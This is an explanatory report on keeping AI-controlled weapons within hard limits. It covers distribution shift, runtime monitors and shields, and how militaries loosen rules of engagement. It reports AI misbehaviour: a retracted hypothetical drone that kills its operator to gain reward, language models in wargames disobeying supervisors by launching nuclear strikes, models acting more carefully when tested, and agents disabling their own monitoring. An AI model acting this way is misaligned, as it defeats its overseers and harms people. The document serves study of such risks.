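These scores all come from tests that broadly resemble the training, whereas an enemy will try to make a battle as unfamiliar as possible. The clearest evidence of what happens when conditions change comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient, then tested it on nine others who responded differently to insulin and food. The two safety limits were to keep blood sugar in the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and to keep an index of medical risk no higher than 5.

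Seven of the eight methods met both limits on the training patients. When the same policies were run on the new patients under the same limits, all seven broke both. They kept blood sugar in range only 74 to 78 per cent of the time, and their risk scores rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth method failed on every patient, in both groups.

The test was severe, because a policy trained on only one patient has little chance to learn how patients differ, and the trials on new patients also lasted seven days instead of one. Training on a wider range of patients would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, weapons designers face a similar problem, since they can vary the weather and terrain in a simulator but have to guess what the enemy will try next. Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety with a separate program that checked the policy's recommendations, which is a form of monitoring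 from outside the policy.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the effect of a change in conditions into a formula:

P(violation) ≤ p₀ + Ls

Here p₀ is the violation rate in the training conditions, s is the distance between those conditions and the actual ones, and L is how sensitive safety is to the change. Suppose, for illustration, that p₀ is 0.01, s is extra wind in units of 10 km/h, and L is 0.05. With 40 km/h more wind than in training, the bound on the violation rate rises from 1 per cent to 21 per cent.

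The formula gives an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower. It also assumes that risk changes gradually. A spoofed position can violate that assumption, because a small change in the received signal may put the drone on the wrong side of the edge. Nobody knows before a war what L is for a particular weapon, or how large the enemy can make s.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A 2020 contest showed how a trained policy may behave when the limits pilots follow in training don't apply to it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams build software for simulated dogfights with guns. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. It won mainly through very accurate head-on gun attacks.

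According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. In US training fights, pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. If each aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, they cover the last 100 feet between them in less than a tenth of a second.

The agent probably broke no limit that anyone had given it, because the contest does not appear to have enforced the 500-foot rule, though people sometimes describe this as software breaking the rules. The rule protects pilots and aircraft, and a collision in the simulator could destroy neither. To make the agent keep its distance, a designer would have had to include that distance in the training or enforce it separately. DeMay and colleagues, who built practice opponents for the teams, warn that extra rewards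 meant to encourage good tactics often encourage unintended ones instead.

The tactic also depended on the agents having perfect information about both planes, which no real aircraft has. At two kilometres, the one-degree sensor error described earlier shifts a plane's measured position by more than the 100-foot gap. This is one reason later flights of trained controllers in a real jet, the X-62A, relied on safeguards outside the policy.

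### The drone that did not kill its operator

The events in a better-known story about a trained weapon breaking its limits never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator, Hamilton said (DroneXL, 2023).

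The Air Force denied the story (Lowry, 2023, *US Air Force denies AI drone 'killed' operator in simulation*). Hamilton then told the conference's organisers that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said in a statement quoted by Jalopnik (*Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*). The War Zone added the correction to its report.

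The story is therefore not evidence of how trained weapons behave, though Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. The drone in the story weighs penalties against rewards. If it loses 100 points for a veto and none for attacking the operator, it scores higher by removing the operator. Deducting points for attacking the operator would still leave other ways to avoid a veto, such as destroying the radio mast. But the story also requires a badly designed reward. If the drone earned points only for attacks its operator had approved, killing the operator would earn it no points.

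### Language models under written rules

Users can set a language model's limits in ordinary words instead of points, which seems closer to giving a soldier an order. Several groups have tested how such models behave in simulated conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. All five initially escalated by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

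The same paper describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 newer models. In some runs, models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and models with stronger reasoning did not avoid the problem. This result bears most directly on hard limits because the models disobeyed an order. When nobody has told a model not to escalate, escalation may show poor judgment but not disobedience.

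Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how well models complied with the legal duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Every model tested chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The gap between models suggests that training can reduce such strikes, but even Gemini 2.5 averaged nearly one per simulation.

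*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation, and found critical gaps. It recorded how accurately the models answered and how often they refused. A refusal may frustrate a staff officer who needs advice, but when a model controls a weapon, not firing is usually the safer error. Even a good score would not show that a model keeps to the rules, because a model can state a rule correctly in a test and still break it during a long simulated war.

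The tests may also change the behaviour they measure, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found. If a model is more careful when a question looks like a safety test, its score will overstate how well it follows rules in actual use. Outside military simulations, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

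### From games and offices to weapons

None of these violation rates estimates how often a real weapon would break its limits. The circle tasks deliberately put the reward partly outside the permitted zone, while a drone might meet a vehicle that could draw it outside its zone on only a few missions. The researchers chose an allowance of 25 and could have chosen a stricter one. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulator may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical uses.

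The language models' results are further removed from real weapons. In the wargames, a model typically plays a national leader and chooses from a list of actions that includes nuclear war. It may respond as if the exercise were fiction, where dramatic moves are normal. A loitering munition has far fewer choices, and its makers would probably not let a general-purpose chatbot decide when it attacks. Office agents work with files and permissions rather than targets, and their mistakes are relevant mainly to military planning software, which also has to interpret loosely worded orders.

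A single violation in a game is enough to show that a training method does not always produce a hard limit, but a perfect record would be much weaker evidence that the limit would hold in combat, because a real enemy can create situations that the game left out. Kwon and colleagues' seven methods all looked safe until the patients changed. In any setting, if designers express a limit as a penalty in points, a large enough gain can outweigh it.

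How much this matters depends on what the policy controls. Designers could let a trained policy fly the hypothetical drone and search for vehicles, but have ordinary code apply the firing rule. The policy could not then add trucks to the target class or raise the cap on attacks. It could still fly the drone past the edge of the box, or approach vehicles from angles at which the classifier makes more mistakes. If the policy also decides when to fire, nothing in its training guarantees that it will hold fire outside the envelope.

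## Monitors that can override a trained policy

Engineers can put a second program, called a runtime monitor, between the policy and the controls instead of relying on training to keep the policy within limits. The monitor checks each command from the policy and replaces any that would break a hard limit. It can be much simpler than the policy because it doesn't have to find vehicles or fly well, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly and treat the policy as a black box.

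One such monitor, Auto GCAS, probably saved an F-16 pilot's life in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The same method could protect a jet flown by a trained policy, because it depends on the aircraft's motion and a terrain map, not on who is flying.

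### When the monitor has to act

A monitor has to keep a vehicle out of every situation from which it could no longer stop before reaching a boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time, so a monitor that waited until it reached the wall would act too late.

A vehicle that approaches an edge at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 40 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², that is 1,600/16, or 100 metres. The table adds allowances for less ideal conditions.

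| Allowance added | Distance at which braking must start |
|---|---|
| None | 100 m |
| Half-second delay before the brakes act | 120 m |
| Position estimate wrong by up to 30 m | 150 m |
| Brakes that deliver only 6 m/s² | 183 m |

Speed matters most, because doubling it to 80 metres a second would raise the basic distance to 400 metres.

A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn. At 100 km/h, with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², its turning circle has a radius of about 96 metres, and it must start turning at least that far from the edge. A margin of 150 metres on each side of the hypothetical 10 km box would leave about 94 of its 100 square kilometres. This margin takes up far less of the box than the one for navigation drift, which took up half of it by the end of the mission.

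### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a monitor that engineers compute before the policy runs. The engineers write the limit in formal logic and build a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm then finds every state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely.

Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of the box along a row of cells and can change its speed by one cell per step. If it moves at three cells a step and has two cells left, it is still inside the box but can't avoid leaving it. Slowing to two takes it to the last cell, and then slowing to one takes it out. The algorithm finds such states by working backwards. It marks each state in which every action leads outside, then each state in which every action leads outside or to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. In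 flight, the shield blocks any action that leads outside or to a marked state.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game against the environment, which may respond in any way the model permits. The controller must be able to stay safe however the environment responds, so the model can include gusts of wind or an opponent. The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct unsafe actions after the policy chooses them.

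*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield is designed for the opponent's worst possible moves, so the agent can learn its task without having to learn to escape by trial and error. In the other, the agent crosses slippery ground near lava. Slips happen by chance, so the designers choose a threshold for how much risk the shield allows. A shield with a threshold above zero lowers the risk but no longer enforces a hard limit.

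The calculation also grows quickly. Dividing the hypothetical box into 50-metre squares gives 40,000 cells. With 36 headings and ten speeds, there are 14.4 million states, before counting altitude. A coarser model is easier to compute, but it has to be conservative, so it will forbid some safe manoeuvres.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions suit vehicles that move smoothly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe region with a function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the monitor accepts only commands that satisfy

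dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If h starts at or above zero, this condition keeps it there.

If h is the distance to the edge, it shrinks at the closing speed, so the rule limits that speed to αh. If α is 0.4 per second, the vehicle may approach at up to 40 metres a second from 100 metres away, 20 from 50 metres and 4 from 10 metres. At the edge, the permitted closing speed is zero, but the vehicle may still travel along the edge.

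This version demands too much of the brakes. Slowing from 40 metres a second on that schedule takes 16 m/s², twice what the vehicle can manage. Ames and colleagues discuss how to choose h when actuators have limits. For this vehicle, h can be the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/16

At 150 metres and 40 metres a second, h is 50, so the rule lets h fall by at most 20 a second. Without braking it would fall by 40, so the monitor requires braking of at least 4 m/s², half the maximum. If the policy commands 5 m/s², the monitor leaves the command unchanged. If the policy commands too little braking, the monitor makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. A larger α makes the monitor act later and brake harder.

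Sensor noise or an inaccurate model can still push the vehicle across the boundary. Ames and colleagues show that the same rule then steers it back. This correction is useful for a robot that drifts out of its lane, but a weapon could do harm before it returns within the boundary.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design switches to a second controller instead of adjusting the policy's commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe one version that makes these checks many times a second:

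1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From there, the monitor simulates the backup controller taking over.
4. If the backup could reach a safe state without breaking a limit on the way, the monitor lets the policy's command through.
5. If not, the backup takes over at once.

For a fixed-wing drone, the safe state could be circling well inside the box. Auto GCAS works this way, with a single backup manoeuvre of rolling level and pulling up. Pilots found this easy to understand and trust because they learn to do the same.

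Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces that proof with checks during operation. In the paper's simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

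Several monitors on one aircraft can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may climb away from the ground and leave the permitted area. That is sensible for a crewed jet, but the designers of a weapon might prefer that the weapon crash inside the permitted area. Unless they rank the limits beforehand, the weapon may break its "hard" limit on area in an emergency.

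### What the proof assumes

The mathematics guarantees that a vehicle will stay inside a boundary only if the model of how the vehicle moves is correct. If the monitor assumes braking of 8 m/s² and starts braking 100 metres from the edge, just enough distance to stop, but the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the vehicle will cross the edge at 20 metres a second. DARPA (2023) reports that when trained agents first flew a real jet, the team found some differences from simulation. Designers can allow for a range of winds or braking rates, but the guarantee then holds only within that range.

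Sensing errors must also stay within a known bound. The 150-metre margin covers a position error of 30 metres, but not a spoofed position that is wrong by kilometres.

A safe action must also be available at all times. Circling is safe only while the drone has fuel, and if the drone has lost its position fix, wind may carry it across a border as it circles. A drone can nearly always hold fire, so that action is easier to guarantee. Once the drone has released a missile, though, the monitor can intervene only if the missile can abort.

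Finally, the monitor itself has to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and also stops the backup controller or the switch, that protection is lost. Running the monitor on a separate computer reduces that risk but adds weight and uses more power.

People can also switch a monitor off. Auto GCAS has an off switch and a "min" mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Its developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Commanders could also switch off a monitor that often blocked legitimate attacks.

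### The box and the combatant

A monitor can enforce several terms of the firing rule by comparing the time with the deadline, counting launches and checking the estimated position against the permitted area. These checks are short enough for an engineer to verify completely. If they alone control the launcher, the policy cannot override them or learn to bypass them.

The limit "attack only combatants" is different because no instrument measures combatant status. The monitor would need software to recognise combatants, and that software could make the same kinds of mistake as the policy's own. An engineer can prove that the drone never fires when the recognition score is below 0.99, but this doesn't guarantee that a person who scores higher is a combatant. If a farmer with a shovel scores 0.995, a monitor working as designed will allow the attack.

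Margins don't solve this problem either. Adding 30 metres of distance allows for a position error of 30 metres, but the difference between a civilian and a fighter can't be measured as a distance. Timing is also harder, because a vehicle approaches a boundary gradually, which gives the monitor time to act, while a soldier can surrender in a second.

Like the drone's second sensor discussed earlier, a second recogniser helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that components that learn from data often share faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap. If the second recogniser repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it removes only half of the false alarms.

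When a monitor can't check a rule, designers can sometimes replace it with one that the monitor can check. For example, a monitor needs only coordinates to enforce a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a listed hospital. The ban protects everyone near that hospital, including people whom a recogniser would misjudge, but it doesn't protect people near a new clinic that is not yet on the list.

### Learned controllers in a real jet

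The best-known flights of trained policies in a combat aircraft took place in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force and DARPA went from installing AI agents to dogfighting a crewed F-16 in less than a year. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came as close as 2,000 feet, four times the usual 500-foot minimum for US training fights.

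The jet carried safety pilots who could take over. It also has a safety trip system that disconnects an experimental controller if it exceeds preset limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this system with letting engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. According to FlightGlobal, DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfights.

A Department of Defense update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said that the team had also developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said the flights had complied with American norms for the ethical use of autonomy. But the update described the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the compliance rested on training and testing, not proof. The agents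 had practised in billions of simulations that included rules of engagement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The Air Force classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders cannot check how often an agent came close to breaking a rule.

The early tests also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that VISTA lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since addressed some of these limitations. In 2026, agents using an infrared sensor pod flew 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*) against a T-38, an American training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). In July 2026, DARPA (2026)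 announced that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 converted for the purpose, with a person supervising.

In September 2024, engineers also flew the X-62A with a mathematically designed monitor based on control barrier functions, as described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). The monitor passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. That is a demanding test, but a person was flying, and a trained policy might produce stranger commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation, using a model of the X-62A, that combined a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with a barrier-function monitor to enforce the geofence.

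Engineers who design monitors do not rely on them alone in the air. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out safety rules for a formation flight with a monitored neural network. The rules require enough distance between the aircraft for a safety pilot to recover if the monitor fails, and they allow flights only in clear weather. A loitering munition would have no pilot on board and no choice of weather once it was in the air.

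### Whether policies come to depend on the monitor

If a monitor catches every mistake during training, a policy may never learn to avoid those mistakes itself. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 agents in simulation. Each agent had to either balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under speed limits. They then ran each trained policy 100 times and compared its performance with the monitor on and off.

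They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the monitor. The table shows how often agents trained using PPO and one type of Simplex monitor docked successfully. Some of these agents lost a little reward each time the monitor intervened during training.

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
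| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, agents trained without the penalty looked best until the researchers removed the monitor. The penalty reduced dependence on the monitor there but did not end it. Agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training could also differ in whether they became dependent. On the pendulum task, success stayed at 100 per cent either way.

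Agents can have a high success rate and still violate limits. With another type of Simplex monitor, agents trained without the penalty docked 83 per cent of the time after the researchers switched the monitor off, but on average they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty broke it in about one step out of 700. Across all the experiments, the most consistent method was to train without a monitor and penalise actual violations. Designers could train a policy this way in simulation and add the monitor afterwards.

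*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a related result for policies that also choose how long to wait between commands. Disabling the monitor and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 across three tasks, so the policies needed more frequent commands. On a simulated quadcopter, one measure of deviation tripled. Because the researchers disabled both at once, the result doesn't separate the policies' dependence on the monitor from the benefits of training with a penalty. It still supports testing a policy with the monitor off before trusting it in a weapon whose monitor might fail.

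### What clean tests prove

Suppose a drone breaks its limit with probability p on each mission. The chance that it completes n independent missions without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no violations can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest remaining p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is slightly too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

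| Independent trials without a violation | Highest violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a drone leaves its box on fewer than one mission in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. At half an hour each, that is 1,500 hours of flying. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about ten violations in 10,000 missions.

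The 14 test points for the barrier-function monitor and the 21 X-62A flights are far too few to show such a low rate. The X-62A teams also changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Strictly, the count of trials starts again whenever engineers retrain a policy.

Testing alone cannot show that a drone meets the standard of commercial aviation, where Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 drones flying continuously. This is a strong argument for monitors, because engineers can prove part of their behaviour and do not have to repeat the proof when the policy changes. Testers can then concentrate on the proof's assumptions, such as how well the drone brakes and how far its position estimate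 can be wrong. Target recognition has no such proof, so 3,000 trials without an error can show at best that the error rate is below about one in 1,000, and only in conditions like those of the tests.

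## How limits are widened in war

A runtime monitor enforces whatever limits its mission file contains, so commanders who want more freedom can get it without defeating the monitor. They can change a number in the file, change who may approve an attack, or stop requiring a person's approval when jamming cuts the radio link. The best evidence on the first two methods comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American air campaign against Islamic State. In both, the limits applied to officers' decisions, so these cases show how people change limits under pressure, not how well a machine keeps to them.

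### How many civilians a strike may put at risk

Before many air strikes, staff estimate how many civilians may die and compare the estimate with a maximum, which US forces call the noncombatant cutoff value. Arkin's ethical governor makes the same comparison, with D as the estimate and D* as the maximum.

Within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, Israel raised the maximum number of civilians its officers could risk killing in an attack. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a New York Times investigation of December 2024, which found that mid-ranking officers could attack a wide range of military targets at a risk of killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier conflicts, the newspaper reported, officers often could not risk any civilian casualties. They could sometimes risk five and only rarely ten or more. JTA's *IDF loosened rules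 of engagement after Oct. 7* notes that the reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials, and found that the military also attacked with less intelligence about each target than before.

The military removed a second limit, on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, according to the Australian newspaper Country News. A limit on each strike doesn't cap the daily total. Suppose an army lets each strike endanger up to 20 civilians and all strikes together endanger up to 100 a day. Five strikes at the maximum would reach the daily limit. Without that limit, 200 such strikes in a day could endanger 4,000 civilians, and each strike would still comply with the rules. On a few occasions, the military's high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 people.

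The estimates were also doubtful. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah quotes the finding that the military often relied on a "crude statistical model" of the risk to civilians. The Times explained that the model estimated how many people were still in a building from phone activity across the whole neighbourhood. Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone activity in the district has fallen by three-quarters. The model would put ten people inside, under the limit of 20. If displaced relatives have moved in and the true number is 50, the strike would still count as within the limit.

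In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, had published similar figures from Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. They also described Lavender, an AI system that had listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

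The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used "means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". The claims about Lavender's role and the 20-second checks are disputed. The military told +972 that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that its databases only helped analysts, who had to check each target themselves. The figures come largely from officers who spoke anonymously, though two separate investigations found nearly the same number.

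It is harder to say how many deaths the higher limit caused. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which the Times used to show the effect of the change. That count can't separate the effect of the new limit from the effect of more bombing, because Israel also carried out far more strikes than in earlier wars, in a crowded territory where fighters lived among civilians.

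The Times reported that in November 2023, amid international criticism, the military halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The rules remained looser than before the war.

An armed drone that read its limit from a file would have applied the new limit of 20 immediately. No officer could have decided that 20 was too many for a particular target in a particular street. Arkin's design requires two separate permissions to change some of its rules, but that would not have prevented this change, because the high command wanted it. A machine could, however, keep an exact record of which limit applied to each attack and when someone changed it. In Gaza, outsiders learned of the higher limit about six months later, from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists.

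### Passing approval down the ranks

US commanders fighting Islamic State gave more people the power to approve strikes. Azmat Khan described the results in a December 2021 New York Times investigation, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Most strikes went through "strike cells", remote operations rooms where controllers, analysts and lawyers worked from video feeds. As the war intensified, ground commanders gained more authority to call in strikes. In Afghanistan, the Trump administration often moved strike approval further down the chain of command to pressure the Taliban.

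Planned strikes, for which staff might study a target for weeks and estimate civilian harm by computer, also became less common. The overwhelming majority were "dynamic" strikes, in which a cell identified a target and attacked it within minutes or hours. The cell might look briefly at a video feed instead of running the computer estimate. On 13 January 2017, a cell attacked a building in East Mosul that it believed Islamic State was using. Three families were sheltering inside, at least one of them on Islamic State's orders.

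The Times obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible. It counted 1,417 civilians killed by strikes in the campaign, but Khan concluded from visits to the sites that the true number was far higher. In July 2016, US special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, but they had hit houses where farmers' families were taking refuge, and more than 120 villagers died.

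None of this separates the effect of delegation from other causes. The war also moved into large cities, where the same procedures would have put more civilians at risk, and Khan found that strikes planned well in advance frequently killed civilians too. The clearest evidence against delegation concerns Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell that carried out a significant part of the air war in Syria. People who worked with it said it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

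Khan found that only one of the assessments recorded a possible violation of the rules of engagement. This may be partly because the command that had approved a strike often assessed it too. But it also suggests that officers could kill many civilians without breaking their rules, because the rules mainly required someone with authority to believe that the target was hostile and the expected harm proportionate. A machine given the same rules could also kill many civilians with few recorded violations.

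In more than half of the credible cases, the weapon killed one or two civilians who entered the target area after it was launched. Any weapon that cannot break off its attack has this problem, whether a person or a program fired it. Khan suggests that a wider camera view or a second drone might have prevented many of these deaths. An autonomous weapon could also have a wider view, but it would need software that recognised people and a way to abort.

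Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who worked on a 2018 study of civilian deaths, told Khan that the military had used more accurate weapons to make attacks it would once have ruled out, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians. Better target recognition could have the same effect. If a commander responds to a halving of a drone's false-alarm rate by sending it into an area with twice the traffic, the expected number of wrongful attacks does not fall.

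The Pentagon tightened its procedures in August 2022, when it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm that provided for new staff and common methods of investigation. But the Trump administration has since significantly cut the resources for investigating such harm, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026, with interim plans to bring decisions about buying drones closer to frontline units. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November as saying that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo discusses authority over acquisition and organisation,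 not approval of strikes, so it doesn't show that the department intends to loosen limits on firing.

### When the radio link fails

In Ukraine, engineers on both sides have reduced the pilot's role in small steps, each of which solved a problem. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands. It often loses both signals just before it hits, because it is flying low and close to the enemy's jammers. Both sides therefore added software that follows a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

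This first step widens the limits only slightly, because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and little can change in that time. A drone that searches for its own target after losing the link could attack a vehicle that no person has looked at.

But much of the equipment a drone needs to follow a target its pilot has marked would also help it choose targets itself. A drone that can follow a marked lorry already has a camera, a processor and some image-recognition software. An engineer could extend "follow the vehicle the pilot marked" to "attack any vehicle of this type" with a software update, so the hardware does little to stop an army from making that change.

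Public evidence is much stronger for the first step, guidance that takes over after a pilot has marked a target, than for the second, full autonomy. Such guidance is in wide use, and Ukrainian makers generally describe the pilot's choice of target as the limit on what their drones do. The best-known claim of full autonomy is about Russia's V2U, and it comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, Russia's enemy. Russia does not appear to have published any limits on where the V2U may search, for how long, or what it may attack.

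A claim about Ukraine is weaker still. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, describes a drone swarm that reportedly cut its communications near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, then chose and struck targets without human input. Kyiv denies fielding such systems, and the article itself says that nobody has publicly confirmed a fully autonomous lethal engagement. Confirmation would be difficult because investigators may be able to learn from a wrecked drone what its software could do, but not whether a pilot was still connected when it attacked.

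*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, says the war in Ukraine has left the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". It would attach the responsibility that the law demands to the commander's choice of program and of areas on a map, instead of to individual attacks. In terms of the firing rule, the commander would answer for A, the permitted area, and for the software that decides what belongs to C, the target class.

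That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a weapon that has no link to a pilot, but it is too early to say that human control has ended. Both armies also fly large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot can see through the drone's camera and steer it until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag, and usually limits the drone to a few tens of kilometres. Drones that have to fly further, or in large groups, need another solution. Over shorter distances, though, an army can use cables to keep its drones working despite jamming, without letting them select their own targets.

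### The revised American targeting doctrine

The American doctrine approved in April 2026 moves in a similar direction. It would let AI start some steps of targeting, but in staff work, not in weapons that have lost their link. Amoussou, summarising Bloomberg's June report, writes that a person started each action under the earlier procedures. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from military operations and advances in AI. The change is therefore hard to attribute to the war in Iran, which had begun only weeks before the doctrine was approved.

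The new edition of the doctrine refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Wondrasek. An "action" could be pointing a satellite at a road, proposing a target or firing a missile, so the phrase isn't enough to support Wondrasek's conclusion that it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. A defence official told Bloomberg that commanders still make the decisions to use force. Wondrasek also reports that the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, but contains no ethical guidelines. Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders can't check which actions the new one includes.

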